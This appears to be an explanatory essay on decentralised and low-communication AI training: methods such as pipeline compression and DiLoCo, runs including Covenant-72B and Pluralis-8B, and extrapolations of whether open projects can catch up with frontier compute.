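Pipeline parallelism avoids this problem by splitting the network into stages of consecutive layers and giving each participant one stage. The first stage processes some text and passes its activations, the numbers its last layer produces, to the next stage. That stage continues from there, and the final stage calculates the loss. Gradients then travel back through the stages, and each participant uses them to update their own layers.

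Participants now have to exchange activations for every piece of text, instead of occasional updates. Pluralis-8B represents each token with 5,120 numbers, so a passage of 4,096 tokens produces about 671 megabits at each boundary between stages. At 200 megabits per second, the minimum download speed for joining the run, sending that much data takes more than three seconds each way, so the computers would spend most of their time waiting.

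Pluralis reduced this traffic about a hundredfold by changing the network itself. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, each layer adds its output to a token's list of numbers instead of replacing the list. A list of two numbers can be drawn as a point on a sheet of paper. If every layer can move that point only along one fixed line, one number is enough to give its position. Pluralis-8B restricts its layers in the same way, to about 51 fixed directions out of 5,120, so about 51 numbers are enough to describe a token.

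If the columns of a matrix U are the permitted directions, the layers' output weights W must have the form

W = ZUᵀ

and training adjusts only Z. The sender subtracts the parts of the activations X that both sides already know, such as the tokens' positions, and sends

C = (X − known parts) × U

The receiver recovers X by multiplying C by Uᵀ and adding the known parts back. The recovery is exact because the layers cannot produce anything outside the permitted directions. Compression cuts the transfer time from three seconds to about 0.03 seconds.

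The restriction makes the network less flexible. Pluralis-8B has about 8.6 billion trainable parameters, whereas the unrestricted version would have about 12 billion. Avraham and colleagues found that the loss of a network with about a billion parameters matched that of a centrally trained reference over roughly 10,000 steps. For Pluralis-8B, the reference network had the same restriction, so that comparison does not show how much the restriction reduces quality at the larger size.

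Slow connections matter less as networks grow. For a stage with L layers and d values per token, calculation grows as L × d², but the activations the stage sends grow only as d. Doubling d therefore quadruples the calculation but only doubles the traffic, so each unit of calculation needs half as much bandwidth. Epoch AI traces this relationship, called the square-cube law, to earlier work on a system named SWARM. The advantage shrinks if a larger network must be split into more stages to fit in memory, because each pass through the network then requires more transfers across the internet.

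### How Agora keeps its copies together

Agora, the system behind Pluralis-8B, has several workers for each stage, each with a copy of that stage's layers. A separate program called a trainer sends each passage through one worker per stage, favouring workers that have been fast so far. The trainer holds none of the weights and needs no graphics card. Hundreds of trainers run at once so that no stage stands idle.

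The copies of a stage drift apart as their workers train on different passages. To correct this, the workers average 5 per cent of their weights every 20 steps, taking a different part each time, so every weight is averaged once in 400 steps. For one transformer layer of Pluralis-8B, this reduces each transfer from about 10 gigabits to half a gigabit. The averaging can run in the background because weights change slowly, whereas a gradient is useful only for the step that produced it.

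When averaging runs in the background, a worker's weights keep changing during the round. Suppose a worker submits a weight of 2.0, and further training raises it to 2.05 before the average comes back as 2.1. Replacing 2.05 with 2.1 would erase the local progress. Agora instead adds 0.1, the difference between the average and the submitted value, and gets 2.15.

Drift also means that workers in the same stage are no longer interchangeable. A worker discards its intermediate results after the forward pass and recalculates them when the gradients return. If the gradients go to another worker, whose weights are slightly different, the recalculated results differ from the originals. Avraham and colleagues tested the effect in a network of about a billion parameters. After 8,000 steps, the loss was about 0.4 higher when gradients could return to any worker in the stage than when they returned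 to the worker that had done the forward pass. For comparison, Pluralis-8B finished with a loss of 2.41.

Pipelines can also use the compression methods described above. *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (2026) applies SparseLoCo separately to each stage of a pipeline.

### Why reinforcement learning suits scattered machines

Reinforcement learning makes a model's better attempts at a task more likely. Producing the attempts takes more processor time than learning from them, but it is easy to divide among many computers. Each computer sends back its attempts as text, and an attempt of several thousand words takes up only tens of kilobytes. The computers do not need to communicate with one another or exchange gradients.

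The computers writing attempts need a recent copy of the weights. In synchronous reinforcement learning, every computer has to wait for the newest version before starting its next attempt. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, computers may use a version a few steps old, often two to five, so they can keep writing attempts while new weights are on the way. The training machines then process each attempt again with the current weights, which adds some calculation.

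INTELLECT-2, a 2025 training run by Prime Intellect, post-trained a 32-billion-parameter model this way, with attempts from more than 800 machines. It discarded groups of attempts that contained nothing to learn from, such as those in which every attempt at a task failed and so none was better than the others. The model therefore had to make more attempts for each training step, and the scattered machines did four times as much computation as the machines that updated the weights.

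Slow connections can still exclude people. A model with 32 billion parameters is 64 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and takes about 2.4 hours to download at 60 megabits per second. With a limit of five steps, a participant with that connection could keep up only if each training step took at least about half an hour. The participant's machine must also be able to run the entire model, unless several machines share it as a pipeline. The method also depends on tasks that a program can score, so it supplements pre-training but does not replace it.

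### Machines that differ, fail and leave

If every computer must finish a step before the next can begin, the slowest one limits the speed of the whole run, and a single failure stops it. Agora largely avoids these problems by sending more work to faster computers and skipping those that do not respond.

The weights a new worker downloads are out of date by the time they arrive, so it joins in stages. For the first 400 steps it only receives averages, which is long enough to refresh every weight once. For the next 100 steps it processes text to prepare its optimiser, but its weights are still left out of the average. Avraham and colleagues saw no significant jumps in the loss when workers joined fully after these steps.

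The researchers tested how well Agora handles workers of unequal speed in a smaller run with about a billion parameters and up to 16 workers per stage. All the workers had the same graphics card, but the researchers slowed some of their connections until the fastest worker processed about ten times as much text as the slowest. Workers also joined and left 87 times each. The loss stayed close to that of a run with equal workers and no departures. Agora can therefore tolerate a tenfold difference in the work that participants complete, though the test did not include chips of different speeds.

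When the researchers added 36 workers with slow response times, some averaging rounds took more than four and a half minutes, and 7 of the new workers shut themselves down after repeated failures. The loss kept falling, but more slowly until conditions improved.

A further experiment kept the workload equal and deliberately made averaging fail by having some workers stop responding and others disconnect halfway through a transfer. Learning slowed most when fewer than about 85 per cent of the expected workers completed each round, and recovered once the faulty workers had gone. As a result, an Agora worker now removes itself after failing two of any three consecutive rounds. The 85 per cent figure comes from a single run in which the kinds of failure changed over time, so the threshold could well differ for another network or averaging schedule.

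In Pluralis-8B, a participant's response time seemed to matter more than bandwidth. Once a machine met the minimum of 200 megabits per second, a faster connection did not let it process more text. Machines with the longest delays processed about 40 per cent less text than those with the shortest, although they also tended to have slower graphics cards.

Google has worked on the same problem for its own data centres. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) divides the chips into groups called learners, which train without waiting for one another. A central program, the syncer, collects one fragment of the weights at a time from the learners and averages their versions. It needs only a minimum number of learners, the quorum, to proceed. Learners that have processed more text count for more in the average.

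A small quorum keeps the processors busy but can harm the network. The team tested this with eight learners on two generations of Google's chips:

| Learners the syncer waits for | Time spent on useful work | Average text score | Average image score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| One | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| One, plus a short extra wait | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

The extra wait, called the grace window, uses the syncer's spare time while the learners are still calculating. This lets each average include more learners without making any learner stop.

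The team also simulated failures in a system of 1.2 million chips. If each chip fails once a year, one fails about every 26 seconds. Decoupled DiLoCo with eight learners spent 88 per cent of its time on useful work, compared with 58 per cent for conventional training that could continue on the remaining chips. The 5-billion-parameter networks trained by the two methods had nearly the same benchmark scores. The method would also suit volunteers who come and go, but the team tested it on Google's own hardware, where every learner can be trusted and the syncer is reliable.

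### The price of more copies

The main cost of low-communication training is that the network learns less from the same amount of compute as the number of separately trained copies grows. Charles and colleagues measured this by training networks on a fixed amount of text for each size. The table gives the difference in loss between DiLoCo and ordinary training:

| Parameters | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
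|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

Larger networks lose less performance when trained as several copies, and the largest networks trained with two copies did slightly better than under ordinary training. With four copies, however, the penalty was no smaller at 10 billion parameters than at 2.4 billion.

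A loss that is 1 per cent higher matters more than it may seem, because reducing loss takes a lot of compute. Charles and colleagues summarised their results in a formula for a network of N parameters trained as M copies:

loss ≈ 19.2 × N^(−0.0985) × M^(0.0116)

To keep the loss constant as the number of copies, M, rises, the network's size, N, must grow in proportion to M^0.118. Training text grows with N in these experiments, so compute grows as N², or roughly M^0.24. Eight copies would therefore need about 1.6 times as much compute as one, and 10,000 copies about nine times as much. Epoch AI's estimates from the same study are 1.5 times for eight copies and, by naive extrapolation, 6 times for 10,000. Neither figure for 10,000 is reliable, because the study stopped at eight copies and the formula ignores that the penalty shrinks as networks grow.

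In the original DiLoCo experiments, adding workers soon stopped helping. When each worker did a fixed amount of training on its own cluster of text, perplexity improved from 15.18 with four workers to 14.91 with 16. Going from 16 to 64 workers quadrupled the compute, but perplexity was slightly worse at 14.96.

A platform with 10,000 machines can keep far fewer than 10,000 copies of the network by splitting each copy across a pipeline of machines. If each pipeline has 100 machines, there are only 100 copies to reconcile. This makes pipelines useful even for networks that would fit on a single machine, though every extra stage adds delay. The number of copies also limited Pluralis-8B. The last stage of its pipeline was the slowest, but Pluralis chose not to add machines there because it expected the extra copies to drift apart and slow learning more than the added speed would help.

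## What have open training projects achieved, and can they catch up with the largest companies?

Open projects have trained a champion chess program, a language model for Bengali and a general language model with 72 billion parameters. In most projects, the organisers chose who could contribute computing power. Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B are the largest pre-training runs so far that let strangers join. Both worked, but they used far less computing power than the biggest companies do. Closing that gap depends mainly on how many machines open projects can attract.

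### The first projects

Leela Chess Zero began in 2018 as a volunteer effort to reproduce AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that had learned chess by playing against itself. Volunteers' computers played the games, and the project's own server trained the network on those games. In 2019 the program won the Top Chess Engine Championship by beating Stockfish, the strongest conventional chess program. Chess suited volunteer computing unusually well because a game takes up little data, has a clear result, and can be played without contacting other computers.

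In *Distributed Deep Learning In Open Collaborations*, Diskin, Bukhtiyarov and colleagues (2021) asked volunteers to help train a language model. They recruited 40 people, 30 of whom spoke Bengali, a language with more than 230 million native speakers but few language models. The volunteers contributed 91 devices, with 15 to 35 usually active at once, and the organisers added 16 rented graphics cards. In eight days, they trained sahajBERT, a network with 17 million parameters.

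On sorting Bengali news articles by topic, sahajBERT scored 92.0 per cent and XLM-R Large scored 90.1. XLM-R Large has 560 million parameters, and its developers trained it for 100 languages on 500 data-centre chips. On finding names in text, sahajBERT scored slightly lower, with 95.5 against 96.5 for XLM-R Large. A small group could compete because it concentrated on a language that large developers had neglected. Only people on an approved list could take part in the run.

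The usual formula for estimating training compute does not fit sahajBERT, because its layers all share the same weights, but its training speed gives an upper limit. The volunteers trained it 1.8 times as fast as eight V100 chips would have, so the chips would have needed about 14.4 days. At their full advertised speed, those chips could have performed 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP in that time.

In 2022, BigScience, a collaboration of more than 1,000 researchers, trained BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters, on 366 billion tokens. Training took 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP, hundreds of times as much as sahajBERT took. The team was open, but it trained the whole network on one French public supercomputer.

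Prime Intellect returned to scattered machines in 2024 with INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model trained on one trillion tokens. At its peak the run used 14 machines, each with eight H100 chips, and Prime Intellect approved every participant. Anyone could join the INTELLECT-2 run without approval, but it started from QwQ-32B, a model the Chinese company Alibaba had already trained, so participants contributed only to a late stage of post-training. Prime Intellect promotes decentralised training, but it ran INTELLECT-3, a larger post-training run, in a centralised setting, according to Epoch AI. It evidently found one site more practical for that job.

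### Covenant-72B: strangers with data-centre machines

Covenant-72B was trained through Templar, which Covenant AI's *Checkpoint-One* describes as its platform for decentralised pre-training. Templar uses Bittensor, a blockchain network that rewards people for contributing computing power. Each round could include updates from up to 20 participants. On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates per round and 16.9 had theirs included, so nearly a third of submissions went unused. Lidin and colleagues planned for some surplus so that a replacement was ready whenever a participant dropped out. At least 70 different participants contributed over the whole run.

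The settings Lidin and colleagues published give a rough idea of the cost. In each round, a participant took 30 steps and processed 192 passages of 2,048 tokens per step, or 11.8 million tokens in total. A round took about 21 minutes, so 16.9 participants would need about 80 days to process 1.1 trillion tokens. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz puts the price of renting a machine with eight B200 chips at about $50 an hour. Renting 24.4 of these machines for 80 days would cost more than $2 million.

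Cruz, whose company Macrocosmos runs a rival project, makes the fair criticism that "almost no one can join" at this price, even though the run formally required no permission.

Lidin and colleagues compared the pre-trained network with INTELLECT-1 and with two models of similar size that their developers had trained in ordinary data centres:

| | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B | K2 | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
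| Parameters | 10 billion | 72 billion | 65 billion | 70 billion |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 6.0 × 10²² | 4.8 × 10²³ | 5.5 × 10²³ | 8.4 × 10²³ |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 32.7 | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 44.8 | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 70.3 | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 63.3 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |

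Covenant-72B was about as good as K2, which used slightly more compute, and was close to Llama 2 on two of the four tests, so training across the internet did not ruin the network. The comparison cannot show exactly how much quality was lost, because the models were trained on different text. Lidin and colleagues suggest that differences in data and training recipes explain Covenant-72B's lower scores, but these differences could equally explain its higher scores. Llama 2 also dates from 2023, and developers have since learned a lot about selecting training text.

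The results were still mixed after Covenant AI trained the network to hold conversations. The network scored higher than K2's chat version on a test of competition mathematics (26.3 versus 19.1) but lower on school-level word problems (63.9 versus 79.0).

Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter network that Nous Research trained with approved participants, shows that compute alone does not guarantee a good result. The checkpoint that Lidin and colleagues tested had been trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, which works out to 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly five times as much as INTELLECT-1. But it scored lower than INTELLECT-1 on all seven benchmarks, and its MMLU score of 24.2 was no better than guessing among four answers.

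In *ImportAI 449*, Clark (2026) described Covenant-72B as a standard language model that people would have enjoyed using in 2023 or 2024, but that was "a bit old fashioned in 2026".

### Pluralis-8B: one graphics card each

Pluralis set a much lower hardware requirement for its run, which lasted from 14 May to 23 June 2026. A participant needed one graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, 80 gigabytes of system memory, a 200-megabit-per-second download connection and a network delay of at most 80 milliseconds. The organisers also excluded most data-centre chips to show that the system did not depend on them.

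Even so, many of the 330 machines were probably not home computers. The median machine had 504 gigabytes of RAM, many times more than a typical gaming PC, and a 703-megabit connection. The L40S, a data-centre card that Pluralis did allow, was the most common model by the end of the run, at 35 per cent. The RTX 4090, a gaming card, fell from about 32 per cent to 9 per cent. These figures suggest that participants rented many of the machines or borrowed them from workplaces.

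Pluralis also did much of the computation itself. It used only its own machines for the first 5,000 of 60,000 training steps, and for the first and last stages of the pipeline throughout the run. Those two stages had 30 per cent of the system's computing power. Pluralis also ran four of the roughly 15 machines in each of the five middle stages. If its machines there were about as fast as the others, the company supplied close to half of the system's computing power.

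The organisers admitted at most 60 outside machines at a time, and the run filled up within two days. Over the whole run, 612 applicants, counted by internet address, tried to join, and 208 succeeded. Those who got in typically waited 5.8 hours. Pluralis could clearly have used more volunteers than it admitted, but applicants numbered in the hundreds, and only tens were active on a typical day.

The formula gives 6 × (8.6 × 10⁹) × (500 × 10⁹), or 2.6 × 10²² FLOP, about a twentieth of Covenant-72B's compute. Avraham and colleagues put the compute actually used at 3.1 × 10²² FLOP.

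Efficiency here means the number of tokens processed for every trillion operations the chips could in theory have performed. Pluralis-8B averaged 4.2, which was 63 per cent of the figure for a Llama model of similar size on a cluster of H100 chips. An organiser using Agora would need about 1.6 times as much theoretical computing power to process text at the same speed. This estimate does not account for any difference in how much the network learns from each token.

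Avraham and colleagues measured learning by the loss. Their centralised reference run had a slightly lower loss than Pluralis-8B, but it stopped after 27,000 steps. Pluralis-8B kept improving after that point. When many participants left at once around step 40,000, it recovered within a few thousand steps.

Pluralis-8B would probably have been better if its training had run to the planned end. Pluralis had planned to lower the learning rate gradually over 154,900 steps, enough to process all 1.3 trillion tokens of its chosen text collection, but it stopped at step 60,000, when the rate was still about 63 per cent of its peak. Networks usually improve noticeably as the learning rate approaches its minimum. Even the full plan would have used much less text than large companies do. Meta trained its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, 30 times as many as Pluralis-8B had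 processed when training stopped.

### Larger networks and shorter runs

Other projects have announced bigger networks, but a bigger network has not necessarily had more training. Cruz calls the 100-billion-parameter Orion-100B the largest training run over the open internet. The run stopped after about two days and 1.1 billion tokens because of the cost. It used 6.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly one seven-hundredth of Covenant-72B's compute.

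Orion-100B was a fairly successful test of the system. Macrocosmos ran three copies of the network, with each copy split across 16 machines that had one A100 chip each. During the training phases, the system ran at about 65 per cent of the speed of machines in one data centre. A single participant's machine would cost about $1.25 an hour, compared with $50 for Covenant-72B. But Macrocosmos rented all 48 machines itself, in five American data centres, and has yet to show that the system would work on strangers' machines. Its first permissionless attempt, a 15-billion-parameter run in June 2025, collapsed almost immediately from overload and deliberate attacks.

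The Teutonic project has replaced Templar on Bittensor. Participants compete to improve a whole network instead of averaging their updates. According to TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live*, an article on a site for Bittensor enthusiasts, a program tests each challenger on 10,000 samples of text. The network with the lowest loss becomes the champion and earns all the rewards until another beats it. This makes contributions easy to judge, but the losers' work is wasted unless somebody builds on it.

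The competition began in April 2026 with a network of 0.9 billion parameters, and its founder promised to reach a trillion. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* is a pre-trained network from a later round. For the next round, greyAll's *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis* describes a network of 110 billion parameters whose weights are still random. The project has made progress but is still far from its trillion-parameter target.

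### Project Tapestry's first tests

Project Tapestry's task is harder in one respect, because its participants keep their own data. In its first trials, which ended on 1 September 2026, four sites in India, Australia and the United States trained and tuned shared models while exchanging only weights. The AI Alliance chose the participants, including Monash University and the Indian consortium BharatGen.

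Tapestry's result was about a third worse when its sites merged their weights half as often, with the same total training. This seems to conflict with the original DiLoCo experiments, in which much less frequent exchanges did little harm. The two projects may have measured different things, or Tapestry's sites may have merged so rarely that each missed merge mattered more.

Unequal hardware added to the problem. The Indian site, which had more chips and a faster network than the Australian one, finished its data first. It merged only a couple of updates from its partner, so it gained little from the collaboration. But when one site lost its connection, the others carried on with the latest update they had received.

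Another trial examined one of Tapestry's main selling points, models that reflect local cultures. Further training on text from a particular culture changed the model's answers to surveys about values but did not significantly change its behavior in open-ended use.

These experiments are small for a project that aims to build a model "more performant than any other". The AI Alliance planned to run further trials with more sites from September to November 2026, and to train a small model from scratch by the end of the year. A frontier-scale training run would start in summer 2027 at the earliest, if the members can find enough compute, data and money.

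### How the runs compare

The table applies the standard formula to every run except sahajBERT. INTELLECT-2 and Tapestry's trials are missing because the formula covers pre-training from scratch.

| Run | Who supplied the computing power | Hardware per participant | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sahajBERT, 2021 | Approved volunteers | Home computer or free cloud service | 17 million | – | under 1.2 × 10²¹ |
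| BLOOM, 2022 | One supercomputer | – | 176 billion | 366 billion | 3.9 × 10²³ |
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | Approved participants | 8 H100 chips | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6.0 × 10²² |
| Consilience, 2025 | Approved participants | – | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ |
| Covenant-72B, 2026 | Anyone | 8 B200 chips | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ |
| Pluralis-8B, 2026 | Anyone, plus Pluralis | 1 card with 24 GB | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² |
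| Orion-100B, 2026 | Macrocosmos | 1 A100 chip | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10²⁰ |
| Marin 535B, 2026 | Donated data-centre chips | – | 23 billion active | 18 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

Covenant-72B used only slightly more compute than BLOOM had four years earlier, and about one and a half times as much as GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in 2020 using roughly 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Covenant-72B is much better than either model because developers now use compute more effectively and train on better text.

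The last row shows how much an open team can achieve with hardware in one place. Marin, a project from Stanford University and the non-profit Open Athena, publishes its code, data recipes and results during training. A foundation set up by Nvidia's Jensen Huang and his wife donated the computing power, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). The network has 535 billion parameters but uses only 23 billion for each token, so the formula counts only those. Pre-training finished on 5 November, according to Dial's *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (2026).

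Marin used about five times as much compute as Covenant-72B in a similar length of time. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) reported that the team would use 11 systems with 72 Nvidia chips each, or 792 chips in total. Covenant-72B had about 135 chips of the same generation contributing at any time, so Marin had nearly six times as many, which is enough to explain the whole difference in compute. The shortage of participants limited Covenant-72B more than the internet connection did.

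Epoch AI's assessment of INTELLECT-1 supports this. On its combined index of benchmarks, INTELLECT-1 scored level with Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a conventionally trained model from the same period that used a similar amount of compute. Epoch AI also estimated that stronger compression would let a setup like INTELLECT-1's train a network eight times larger, in a run with 64 times as much compute, without faster connections. Having the machines communicate while they calculate could allow another fourfold increase in compute. Together these changes would allow a run of about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 30 times Covenant-72B's, if someone could assemble enough machines.

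### When would the trends meet?

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest companies were using about 1,000 times as much compute for a training run as the largest decentralised projects. Its example of a frontier model was Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI. But decentralised runs had been growing by about 20 times a year, and frontier runs by only 5 times. If both rates continue, the gap shrinks by a factor of 20 ÷ 5 = 4 each year, and the time until it closes is:

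years = ln(gap) ÷ ln(decentralised growth ÷ frontier growth)

A 1,000-fold gap would take ln(1,000) ÷ ln(4), or 5.0 years, to close. Epoch AI gives five and a half years, which corresponds to a gap of about 2,000-fold. Either way, decentralised training would catch up around 2031.

The answer depends heavily on the growth rate. Epoch AI derives this rate from a 600,000-fold increase since 2020, which works out to about 20-fold a year if the increase took four and a half years, 14-fold if it took five, and 9-fold if it took six. The earliest projects were also tiny experiments, and fast growth is easier from such a small base.

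More recent growth has been slower. The compute used in the largest run grew eightfold between INTELLECT-1 in late 2024 and Covenant-72B in early 2026, or about fivefold a year. Compute for frontier runs has grown at the same rate, so the gap will not close if both rates continue.

No later run in the table narrows the gap. Had the record kept growing 20-fold a year, it would have reached roughly 10²⁵ FLOP by December 2026, but Covenant-72B was still the largest decentralised run, at a twentieth of that. Meanwhile, the frontier presumably advanced. If Grok 4 used 1,000 times as much compute as the biggest decentralised runs, it used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Another year of fivefold growth would bring the frontier to 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about 5,000 times the compute of Covenant-72B. This is only an extrapolation, because companies seldom publish such figures.

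| Gap at the start | Decentralised growth per year | Frontier growth per year | Years to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 times | 5 times | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 14 times | 5 times | 6.7 |
| 1,000 | 9 times | 5 times | 11.8 |
| 5,000 | 20 times | 5 times | 6.1 |
| 5,000 | 9 times | 5 times | 14.5 |
| Any | 5 times | 5 times | Never |

One slow year does not prove that the trend has ended. These projects are few, so a single well-funded run could restore it. Even if growth returned to 20-fold a year, the expected date would still have moved from about 2031 to about 2033.

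A decentralised project would also have to use more FLOP than the companies to match the quality of their models, because training many separate copies is less efficient.

### How many machines could join?

Growth of 20 times a year also cannot continue once a project runs out of machines to add. Epoch AI used three comparisons to estimate that limit.

Folding@home is the largest volunteer computing project so far. It simulates how proteins move, which helps in the search for drugs. In April 2020, when it was working on Covid-19, more than 700,000 volunteers gave it a combined speed of 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. A network with that speed could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, which is enough to train a model like the original GPT-4 but about a twenty-fifth of the compute used to train Grok 4.

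Bitcoin shows how much computing infrastructure people will build when they are paid. Epoch AI valued the Bitcoin network's machines and buildings at about $30 billion, roughly the price of a one-gigawatt AI data centre. A data centre of that size could support a training run of about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than any company had used at the time.

The world's stock of AI chips is larger still, equivalent to 15.7 million H100s in late 2025, while the largest single data centre had about 300,000. One per cent of the stock would equal about half of that data centre's capacity, and some chips sit idle for long periods.

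From the first two comparisons, Epoch AI concluded that decentralised networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000, which would allow 50 to 5,000 times as much compute with longer training runs. Epoch AI thought compute could therefore keep growing at its current rate of 20 times a year for another three to six years. But at that rate, a 50-fold increase takes only 1.3 years and a 5,000-fold increase takes 2.8. The estimate of three to six years is right only if the limits also rise about fivefold each year.

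If the limits stay where they are, decentralised training does not catch up. In the Bitcoin case, decentralised runs would reach their limit of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP after 2.8 years, when frontier runs would use about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or 16 times as much. The gap would then start to widen again. In the Folding@home case, frontier runs would always use at least about 200 times as much compute as decentralised ones. Without these limits, the two trends would meet after five years at about 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP, some 500 times more than the Bitcoin estimate allows.

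Epoch AI's starting figure for the speed of Covenant AI's network also needs correcting. It was 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, which would make a frontier data centre about 300 times as fast. The settings published by Lidin and colleagues imply about 8 × 10¹⁶ with all 20 participants, which would make a frontier data centre nearly 4,000 times as fast. The lower figure also fits Epoch AI's conclusion better, since Folding@home was 30 times as fast as the lower figure but less than three times as fast as Epoch AI's figure.

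The Folding@home estimate may be too low, because it reflects the computers people owned in 2020. The project got an average of about 3.5 trillion operations per second from each volunteer. The machines in the Pluralis-8B run each had an advertised speed of about 400 trillion operations per second and used 24 per cent of it. If 700,000 people joined with such machines, they could perform about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, slightly more than Grok 4's estimated compute.

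But that many people are unlikely to join. Folding@home accepted ordinary laptops and attracted much of its support during a pandemic. Pluralis required a powerful graphics card and had 612 applicants, fewer than one for every thousand Folding@home volunteers. Folding@home's computers could also work on separate simulations, while computers training one network must keep exchanging data. Diskin and colleagues found that recruiting volunteers was still an unsolved problem, because people have to care about the particular model being trained.

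The Bitcoin comparison is about money, since Bitcoin machines can do only one calculation and cannot train neural networks. Miners invest because the network pays them in a currency they can sell. Covenant-72B also rewarded its participants, and it gathered the most compute of any decentralised run so far. But someone has to keep buying the currency, and an investor with $30 billion to spend on training could get more from an ordinary data centre. Epoch AI expects the largest companies to keep building data centres for this reason.

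That objection doesn't apply to idle AI chips, because somebody has already paid for them. But their owners could rent them out or use them for their own work, so they would need a reason to lend them to a shared project. Probably only a small fraction would be available at a price a volunteer project could afford.

Even if decentralised projects never catch up, they could follow the frontier at a steady distance. If frontier compute grows fivefold a year, a run with 1,000 times less compute than the frontier matches what the frontier used 4.3 years earlier, and a run with 5,000 times less matches what it used 5.3 years earlier. The models may be less outdated than that, because the projects can also use better data and newer methods. Clark's comparison of Covenant-72B with models from 2023 and 2024 would put it only two or three years behind.

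An open project can also avoid much of the gap by starting from a model that a company has released, because it then needs compute only for its own improvements. INTELLECT-2 did this using reinforcement learning, the kind of training that scattered machines handle best. Such a project still depends on companies to keep releasing strong models, and its participants have no say in how those models are first trained.

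## Why might broad participation speed up AI progress?

Open projects have far less compute than the largest companies and may never catch up. The argument that they could still speed up AI progress rests on the other things participants bring. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. More participants bring more ideas and run more experiments.
2. A shared network lets each participant build on what others have taught it.
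3. Sharing reduces the amount of work that people duplicate.
4. Participants have data and tasks that companies lack.
5. Therefore AI capability rises faster than it would if companies worked alone.

Each premise is partly true, but it is harder to tell how large the effects are and whether they would advance the frontier or only the projects that trail it.

### The four premises

More people can test more ideas, and a large crowd will include talented people whom no AI company has hired. But *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) points out that the usual economic models wrongly treat researchers as interchangeable. These models imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models, which Tadepalli finds implausible. The objection applies only partly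 to an open platform, because the platform needs only a few excellent contributions and a larger crowd should contain more people able to make them. Someone still has to find those contributions, which is difficult on a platform that accepts any task.

The second premise underlies Gesmundo's multiagent system. The system's speed-up came only from running more machines, but its small gains in accuracy are slight evidence for the premise. These gains were mostly on the tasks added last, which suggests that newcomers benefit most from an established network. However, AI researchers already build on one another's work through papers, code and open-weight models. A shared network would add only the improvements that users now mostly keep in private copies.

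Duplication is common. Several companies train separate models on much the same public text, and useful discoveries can take a long time to spread. Players of AI Dungeon, a text game built on a language model, found that such models solve problems better when told to reason step by step, but AI companies took a while to start training models to do this. Some duplication is useful, however, because a second team that repeats an experiment may catch a mistake, and teams that cannot see each other's work are more likely to try different approaches.

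The fourth premise has the most specific support. At the AI Alliance's Paris workshop, Michitaka Tsuda of Japan's Open Data Spaces project argued that organisations hold much of the world's most valuable data. For legal or commercial reasons, they often cannot send factory records, scientific measurements or institutional archives to a central training site.

It is unclear how much the lack of such data slows AI down. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites several economists and AI researchers who think a shortage of good data could hold back progress. It also cites a study that found most improvements in algorithms let developers get more out of the data they have. The paper distinguishes between narrow capabilities, which help with AI research itself, and broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. Hospital records would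 mainly improve broad capabilities, so they could make a network much more useful to doctors without helping anyone build the next network.

The AI Alliance goes further and says the frontier "can only advance if collaboration expands". Recent history contradicts this. According to measurements Tadepalli cites, the length of task leading models can complete has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, while over the same period, by the Alliance's own account, frontier AI was moving into fewer hands.

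### Three kinds of faster progress

The conclusion that capability "rises faster" can mean three things. The frontier may advance, so that the best AI system can do something no system could before. Existing abilities may spread to more people. Or the gap between leaders and followers may shrink.

Suppose the best company's model can complete software tasks that take a skilled person 20 hours, while the best open model can complete 5-hour tasks. If the company's model improves to 30 hours, the frontier has advanced. If a thousand more businesses start using the 5-hour model, existing ability has spread. If the open model improves to 15 hours, the gap between the two models has shrunk, but the company's customers already had a model that could do those tasks.

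Free software can spread the ability to use AI without improving the best systems. If a donor paid programmers to improve free machine-learning libraries, the ready-made code that other programs use, the main effect would probably be a shorter delay between a research paper and its use in thousands of products. In image recognition, good libraries let almost any programmer train a network to sort pictures, but they did not in themselves make the best networks more accurate.

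The donor might have little effect on frontier research because companies already build the tools they need and often release them. Facebook developed PyTorch, a widely used library, and volunteers have not had the resources to keep up with it. Volunteers' work could be more valuable in areas that companies neglect, such as software testing.

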